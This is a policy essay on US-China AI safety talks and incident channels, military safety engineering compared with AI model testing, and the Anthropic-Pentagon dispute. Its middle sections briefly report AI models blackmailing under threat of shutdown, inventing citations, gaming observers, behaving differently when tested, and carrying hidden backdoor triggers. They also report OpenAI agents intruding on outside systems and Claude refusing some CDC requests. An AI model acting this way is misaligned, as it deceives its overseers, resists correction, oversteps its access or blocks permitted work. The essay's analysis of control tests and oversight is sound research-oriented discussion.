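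Verification has a different weakness in that it is useful only when there is an agreement to verify. The Trump administration opposes international limits on AI, so there is currently no such agreement. The research will take years, so it shouldn't wait for one. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want the US government to support it.

### A lock for the other side's bombs

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Helping its enemy secure these weapons was in America's interest, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on a study by Jeffrey Ding, add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

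AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the system they protect than a lock is from a bomb. A lock doesn't make the bomb more powerful, but a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product or weapon. The Americans also had a lock that worked, while nobody yet has an equivalent for AI, so governments would be sharing unfinished research. And a country with better locks might feel able to spread its weapons more widely, just as a developer with better safety tools may build a riskier system.

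Still, the precedent shows that a government can benefit from helping a rival with safety. The Americans gained from helping the Soviet Union even if they got nothing in return.

### What Chinese officials mean by safety

The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security, so translators of Chinese AI policy have to choose between the two. In 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments organised by a think tank under the industry ministry. Bucknall and colleagues describe the commitments as focused on safety, but their reference list gives the title as "Artificial Intelligence Security Commitment".

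The same problem affects China's main official document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The same Chinese word is translated as "safety" in the title and "security" in the committee's name. The first version covers many of the dangers that concern Western researchers, including AI that helps non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. It also warns that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans, though this warning comes at the end of a section on ethics.

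*Ānquán* also covers political content. In February 2024 the same committee published basic requirements for public chatbots, which list 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". A Chinese official who offers to exchange *ānquán* tests could mean tests that cover pathogens, runaway agents or jokes about the Communist Party. An American government that wants less "censorship" in AI would not want to help with the last kind.

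Senior officials prioritize human control in diplomatic settings. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October 2026 that China and the United States should ensure that AI's development "remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). That phrase could cover both a chatbot that ignores its user and an AI that launches missiles.

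In one text, scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy single out AI-enabled cyber incidents, which a government could mistake for deliberate escalation, and biological misuse by small groups or individuals. Weapons and cyberattacks also came first in the American and international surveys, so specialists in both countries seem to fear similar things. But the views of a few scholars at one university don't show how Chinese experts in general would rank the risks, and China has no published equivalent of the IST survey.

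### Scientists who talk without their governments

Unofficial meetings, which diplomats call Track II dialogues, kept going when official ones stopped. The best known in AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on verification. Bucknall and colleagues cite that call as a reason for including verification in their analysis.

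Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua have run another dialogue, on AI in national security, for seven years. Edelman, one of the Americans involved, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that it happens in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He counts the wider political relationship among the main obstacles to progress, even in talks without officials.

Scientists can explore ideas that would embarrass a minister, and they can agree on them without anyone's approval. But without that approval, the red lines they draw don't restrain governments or companies. Only officials can set up an alert system or let inspectors into a data centre.

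### The first official talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The mismatch is less clear in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), which lists officials from China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the participants.

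The two sides differed more clearly over the meeting's purpose. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's foreign ministry led its delegation and treated AI as another subject that could steady the relationship, much as climate talks had done. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

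Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say the two leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mentions only the agreement about the decision to use the weapons, and calls it the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by then. The Geneva channel did not continue after Biden left office.

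*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua, found it remarkable that the two governments had held no official talks for more than two years, given how quickly AI was developing. The paper came after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks.

### One agreement in two vocabularies

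Before Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. After the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists these together as the seventh of eight items.

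According to the American version, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), both leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese list, however, uses "AI" throughout.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Stated purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
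| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| International rules | Opposed | In favour, with the United Nations at the centre |

The last row matters more than the names. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the agreement became public, a Chinese spokesman called for a global system built around the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), and described talks with Washington as an important path to AI that benefits everyone. Wang later spoke of the two countries discussing "globally applicable rules and standards". China therefore sees the dialogue as a possible start to global governance, which the United States wants it to avoid. The two governments can still exchange warnings,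 because that doesn't require them to agree on global governance.

### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plans in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to set up a direct channel for serious incidents and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement "firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences. China's public summary from September mentions neither testing nor human control.

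Officials can exchange testing practices without exchanging the tests themselves. Comparing how long testers have with a model, or how they report uncertainty, involves only protocols, which are easier to share. But discussing how to get the most out of a model in a cyberattack test involves sharing what Bucknall and colleagues consider most sensitive.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent abroad. At the meeting, Xi called for closer contact to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Trump opposed global AI regulation at the wider summit there, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*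 (2026).

The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he described it accurately, the agreement goes well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But his two phrases set different limits. A small drone that picks its own target would break the first rule, but may not break the second if nobody considers one drone strike a major action. Xinhua reports Xi's remark about human control as a general appeal, not a military commitment.

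Bessent did not mention a session of the dialogue itself in his interview. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a separate date for one.

### What happens after a warning?

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements leave out who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report, and what either side should do after an alert. Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could safely settle most of these questions. They suggested a common definition of an AI incident and rules on who should receive which information, because such standards needn't reveal how anyone's models work.

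In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have found an American intruder on a government computer and assumed that Washington had sent it. A prompt call could have helped, but the White House can't warn anyone about an incident it hasn't heard of, so the channel also depends on how quickly companies report to their own governments. Someone would then have to decide whether a break-in that exposed no patient records was serious enough to mention. If the threshold were too low, the two governments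 would soon start ignoring each other's messages.

### Is the channel worth having?

The best argument for the channel is that one country might mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, compares the channel to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warns that without shared criteria, a technical failure could still look like aggression. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. This seems right to me, because officials who have never spoken are unlikely to believe each other in a crisis.

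Sceptics can point out that the 2024 dialogue met once and that its successor has no published procedures. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Both leaders can look responsible by announcing talks, whether or not the talks change anything.

A dishonest government could also abuse the channel. After a deliberate cyberattack, it could claim that one of its models had escaped, and the victim would have no quick way to check. A dishonest government might also learn from a genuine warning which American systems were failing. An honest government has reasons to stay silent too, since sending a warning means admitting that it, or one of its companies, has lost control of something.

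Another worry is that China could use safety talks to bargain for chips. Brookings says the two sides still have to settle how the talks relate to export controls. There is little sign of such a bargain so far, since Washington tightened the controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent also insisted that American companies must keep their technological lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. It looks more likely that disputes over chips will end the talks.

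On balance the channel seems worth having, because it costs little and need not transfer any technology. It can help when a government wants to explain an accident, but it offers little protection against a government that means harm. It also does not make models safer.

Chinese and American specialists have suggested similar next steps. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposes narrower work, such as agreeing on terminology and running joint or parallel exercises. In a parallel exercise, both governments would work through the same invented incident separately, then compare when they would have called, whom they would have called, and what they would have said. This would show the missing thresholds and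 duties without revealing either side's models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they could order such an exercise without first agreeing on what to call the technology.

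## Does "safe" mean the same thing for a weapon system as for an AI model?

A defence engineer calls a weapon safe when a responsible official has accepted the remaining risk of accidental harm in a stated use. An AI company that calls its model safe usually means that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities, refuses harmful requests and does what its developers intended. A model can meet either standard and fail the other, so armed forces that adopt commercial models need both kinds of evidence. The American offices that would check this evidence are short of staff.

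### How defence engineers decide that a system is safe

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) sets out the American military's standard method for managing hazards. Engineers first list the hazards of the whole system, including its operators, in the environment where it will operate. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, choose remedies and check that they work. An official with the right authority must accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. The programme then keeps looking for new hazards until it disposes of the system.

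This grid turns the two ratings into a level of risk:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic (death, or a loss of $10 million or more) | Critical (such as permanent partial disability) | Marginal (such as an injury that costs a day's work) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
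| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. A hazard that could kill even one person is never rated "low" risk, however unlikely it is, unless engineers eliminate it. But the grid puts one death and a million deaths in the same severity category.

The standard also ranks remedies. The best is a design without the hazard, followed in order by a safer design, built-in protective devices, and warnings. Procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone when a hazard could kill.

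A weapon is supposed to kill, so only unintentional harm is a mishap under the standard. A 2023 amendment added a definition of civilian harm and a direction for programmes to consider requirements for reducing it, according to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023). One feature officials had in mind was a way to abort an attack after launch.

### How AI companies test a model

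AI companies begin by testing the model itself, before anyone has decided exactly what it will be used for. They check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it misbehaves when it has the chance. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave leading models access to a simulated company's email. In one scenario, models facing shutdown learned that an executive was having an affair, and they regularly resorted to blackmail.

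Other tests use conversations representative of real use. In these, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes presented facts or citations that its written reasoning showed were invented. Such tests describe a model's general tendencies, but not how often it would mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher.

### One targeting model, two methods

Suppose an army wants a general-purpose model to help analysts pick targets. The model analyzes drone video and intercepted messages, then proposes targets with reasons. An analyst approves or rejects each proposal before a commander orders a strike. Parts of this system already exist. Maven, a Pentagon project, finds and labels objects in imagery, and the Israeli military has used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages in Gaza.

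A defence engineer would list hazards such as a mistranslated message, a misidentified vehicle or an undercount of nearby civilians. One Israeli algorithm estimated the number of civilians from mobile phone data, so it missed children without phones and people whose phones were switched off. Any of these errors could kill people, so the engineer would put them all in the highest severity category.

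To estimate likelihood, suppose the model makes 1,000 proposals a month, 1% are wrong, and analysts catch nine out of ten wrong ones. Analysts then approve one wrong target each month (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1), which is a high risk. If the army would tolerate only one wrong approval per million proposals, analysts would have to catch 9,999 of every 10,000 wrong ones. Training won't achieve that, especially because people tend to accept a machine's advice, a habit that respondents to the IST survey feared in nuclear warning.

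The engineer would therefore want to change the design, perhaps by requiring confirmation from a second sensor. The second check has to be independent. For example, if a second analyst reads a translation by the same model, one error can mislead both analysts.

Proving that a system meets a very low error target is also hard. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent trials without an error. Engineers can't estimate the reliability of software as they would that of hardware, so the standard has them assess how much control the software has and how much harm it could do. For a targeting model with several independent safeguards, the standard would probably require engineers to analyse the requirements, architecture and design, and to test safety in depth. With weaker safeguards, they might also have to analyse the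 code.

This analysis works poorly on a neural network. Engineers can read the code that runs the model, but its behaviour comes from as many as trillions of learned numbers that they can't interpret the same way. If the analysis is incomplete, the programme records a serious or high risk, but the standard doesn't ban the system. The programme's manager decides whether to pay for more analysis or prepare a formal request for someone to accept the risk. A representative of the future users must also agree. The army could therefore accept a system without the proof of safety it wanted.

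The AI company's tests for hacking and biological weapons provide almost no information about whether the model would misread video, but its honesty tests could show whether it tends to invent evidence. An alignment researcher would also ask how developers had trained the model. If they rewarded it whenever an analyst accepted a proposal, it might have learned to make proposals that were convincing rather than correct. In an earlier experiment, a robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so people watching thought it had succeeded.

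The table shows which faults each method would probably find in the targeting model.

| Fault | Defence safety engineering | AI company's tests |
|---|---|---|
| It mistranslates a local dialect | Likely to find it by testing in the language of the operation | May miss it if general tests omit the dialect |
| Analysts approve proposals too quickly | Likely to find it, because operators are part of the system | Usually miss it, because they examine the model alone |
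| It invents evidence for a target | May find the wrong target but not the cause | Honesty tests look for this |
| It has learned to persuade instead of being right | May miss it if testers count approvals as successes | Alignment tests look for this, with mixed results |
| It behaves better when it recognises a test | Likely to miss it | Sometimes detect it but can't reliably correct for it |
| It could help someone make a pathogen | Outside the stated use | Tests of dangerous abilities look for this |

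### The charge of "safety co-option"

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, published in April 2025, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now argue that AI companies use the terms of safety engineering without its rigor. Their main example is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Someone must decide how much risk is tolerable before engineers can argue that the system meets that limit. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead describes a target based on a safety case, so the developer who makes the argument also chooses what it has to prove.

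Khlaaf and West also object to vague goals such as not causing a "large-scale catastrophe". Safety engineers set numerical limits on failure. At the lowest of four "safety integrity levels", a protective function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest only 0.001% to 0.01%. A filter that blocks 99% of attacks would be on the border between the lowest level and the next. Even that comparison makes the filter look more reliable than it is, because attackers can repeat whatever works.

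Khlaaf and West care as much about who sets the limits on risk as about the limits themselves. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of both measuring the risks and deciding which are acceptable, and of using a supposed race with China to justify weaker limits.

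They argue this weakens the armed forces that buy the models. An officer who sees the words "safety case" or "red-teaming" may assume the usual military rigour and approve a model that has passed only general tests. Its mistakes can build up as one AI system's output feeds the next, from translation to target selection to damage assessment. Commercial models also give adversaries new ways to attack, through suppliers or training data shared with the public versions.

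The point about a defined use is hard to dispute, since aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and not vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West's historical argument, that established American safety limits came largely from broad democratic deliberation, is weaker. According to a 2005 briefing from NDIA, a defence industry association, a committee chose the military standard's probability figures. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it had "seemed unapproachable".

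The companies' definitions haven't formally displaced the military standard either. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the amended version as active. The clearest recent loss of scrutiny came when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office the month after the paper appeared. He later said he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The looser language may have made such choices easier to defend, but there is little evidence that it caused them.

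### Can anyone certify a model with no fixed use?

Developers can reply that a general-purpose model has no single use to certify. The same model may translate messages and write software, and engineers could have to repeat every hazard analysis for each new version. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Some dangers also have little to do with the intended use. An engineer studying target selection, for example, has no obvious reason to ask whether the model might copy itself to an outside computer.

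Military specialists accept that their methods need improvement. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, though officials had not yet decided whether to revise it. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, recommended moving to continuous testing and preparing to test new technologies.

But this reply doesn't excuse an army from testing its targeting system, which has a fixed use even though the model inside it doesn't. The system works with particular sensors, analysts, languages and enemies. Engineers can test it while treating the model as a component they don't fully trust, and repeat the relevant checks when the supplier changes the model. This is much harder for an assistant that staff can use for almost anything, so an army has to rely more on general tests of the model and limits on what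 it can access.

### When a better model picks more wrong targets

In 1991 an ordinary software timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace errors of this kind through explicit rules. CNAS argues that misalignment is a different problem because a model can be very good at pursuing an objective that nobody intended.

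It gives the example of an AI agent trained to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to go right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went right.

A targeting model could fail in the same way. Suppose every missile launcher in its training images stood beside a radio mast, and the model learned to look for masts. It would pass any test that used similar images. Suppose the army then used it in a country with 100 masts, only 10% of which had a launcher nearby. A weak version that found 50 masts would propose about 45 wrong targets, while a better version that found 90 would propose about 81. Greater ability would make this model more dangerous, although it helps a model that is merely inaccurate.

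A realistic field trial would probably expose the problem with the masts, but it might not expose a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. In some 2025 alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be being tested, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. Anthropic researchers have trained other models to misbehave only after a particular trigger. These models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training didn't remove the fault.

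War makes such faults more likely to matter because it creates situations that nobody tested, and an enemy will look for them. CNAS acknowledged in March 2026 that some of the experiments were contrived and that models had so far behaved worse in experiments than in real use. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government service. Those incidents make the concern less hypothetical, but they don't show how a model would behave in a weapon system. Researchers have done little work on whether military settings make misbehaviour more likely.

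### What alignment research can offer an army

Alignment researchers can't yet supply a reliable probability for the risk grid, but they can help testers look for faults that ordinary trials miss and help engineers limit the damage. The most useful method for a military may be a control test of the kind the British institute's researchers study, in which a red team gets the same access to email or code as the model and tries to do harm undetected. This suits defence engineers, who are used to assuming that a component will fail and testing the barriers around it.

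Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. CNAS warns buyers not to reject a model simply because this reasoning contains something suspicious, since developers might then train models to hide such reasoning. It also recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can be used to check another's and a single fault doesn't affect every system. Cryptographic records could help buyers verify how a developer trained a model without revealing all the developer's secrets.

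Companies usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a military model may have to keep secrets, deceive an enemy or support an attack. It must do so only with authorisation, and it must never deceive its own commander. Teaching a model that distinction is harder than teaching it to be honest with everyone. Disagreement over how to handle such problems also contributed to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract limits on military use.

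### Do the testing offices have the staff and authority?

They have too few staff and gaps in their authority, but Congress has asked for some of the work. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard ways to assess AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. It also requires intelligence agencies to set standards for testing AI before they buy it.

The Pentagon's independent weapons testing office is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 (Scanlon, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). The office had 45 positions by September. It gained units for cyber and space but lost the directorate that handled emerging technologies. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff were responsible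 for more programmes, some outside their expertise. An office in this position would struggle to add alignment specialists.

*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (Defense One, 2025) reports that former officials said the staff cut might not affect safety, since the services still test their own weapons. GAO identified a greater risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of a fault reaching troops. Outsiders may now find it harder to learn of such a case, because the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports in August 2026 (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

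The testing office's formal mandate does not cover a fast route for buying new weapons. Scanlon reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on this route. An army could therefore get a targeting model through a programme that the office never examines. Even when testers do find a fault, a separate authority decides under the safety standard whether to accept the risk.

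The Pentagon's responsible AI office, which is supposed to help keep its AI safe and trustworthy, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to GAO's October findings, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage.

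The meaning of "responsible" has changed too. GAO notes that under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, responsible AI means using models without company policies that might limit lawful military uses. A commander could meet that definition without any evidence that the model picks the right targets.

Safety engineers need a record of real failures, whichever method they use. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a draft programme that would provide one by letting Pentagon staff and contractors report AI systems that cause unintended harm, perform much worse than expected or operate outside approved limits. Engineers already use accident reports to revise their risk estimates for conventional weapons.

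## Who decides how armed forces may use a commercial AI model?

In the United States, the government decides what its forces may lawfully do with an AI model, and a developer can normally refuse to sell one. It is less clear what the government may do to a developer that will sell only with conditions. Anthropic offered the Pentagon conditional terms, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. A federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that this was illegal retaliation. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second declaration, made under a different law.

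### From refusing military work to seeking it

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis project. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024. It then removed those words but kept a ban on using its tools to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said the old wording had made it unclear whether the company could help DARPA secure widely used software.

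AI companies later loosened their limits on military use further. In November 2024 Meta, whose terms also barred military use, opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors. Days earlier, reporters had revealed that researchers linked to China's military had adapted one of those models. Meta argued that American open models should become the world standard before Chinese ones did. In December OpenAI agreed to help Anduril, an arms manufacturer, improve its defences against drones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the work would protect American troops. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, citing global competition for AI leadership.

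American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. That year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies should use AI to gain military superiority. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that summer it also made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

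The companies gave reasons of principle, but they also wanted the business, which was worth more than these agreements suggest. Anthropic later estimated that losing its work for the Pentagon and defence contractors, along with other federal business, could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare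 and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic had different reasons for its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run such weapons, given the harm a mistake might cause. It also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, American agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. An AI system could quickly turn millions of these records into profiles of individuals, which would take human analysts years.

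Both limits were contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The limits had been in force while the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use". Amodei kept exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred.

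### An ultimatum and two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which implied that the company was a danger to national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to compel it to supply Claude without limits, which implied that the company was essential.

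Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

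Michael then wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close here". The Pentagon later ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Hegseth relied on two laws to apply it to Anthropic. The company had to challenge them in different courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

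| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible source of harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts that create a risk | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise *subverting* a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise *manipulating* a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Certain information technology that federal agencies buy |
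| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost 2–1 on 25 September |

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off in a war?

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The Pentagon produced no evidence that this was possible. Anthropic gave the California court a detailed account of how Claude Gov works, which the government did not rebut. Once the model is installed, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read users' prompts. To update it, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving.

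The government then narrowed its argument. In a court statement on 17 March, Michael repeated the warning about interference during an operation, but a week later he mentioned only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

The Pentagon's tests might not catch deliberate tampering by a supplier. Anthropic researchers have trained models that passed standard safety tests and misbehaved only after a particular trigger. But any AI developer could tamper with a model in this way. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference left was its distrust of Anthropic.

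The Pentagon distrusted Anthropic partly because of two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The second incident concerned the American operation on 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

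Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting in December 2025 that they would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. If he described the meeting accurately, this is the strongest fact on the government's side, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception. But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits, so an officer who went ahead without calling would have broken the contract, but that would not have stopped Claude from working.

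### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under the 2010 law. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway.

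The officials' own statements were the best evidence of motive. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo said the company became a greater risk when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing also counted against the government, because no official had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public, and Michael finished his risk memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

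The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that officials acted only when the company refused a contract term. Judge Lin didn't accept that the refusal alone explained their actions. The government had said in its own filings that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed, so accepting the term wouldn't have removed the supposed risk.

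She also found that the 2010 law didn't fit Anthropic's conduct. Congress wrote it to stop covert acts such as hiding malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She found, too, that Hegseth had skipped required steps. His department's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but he used one from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

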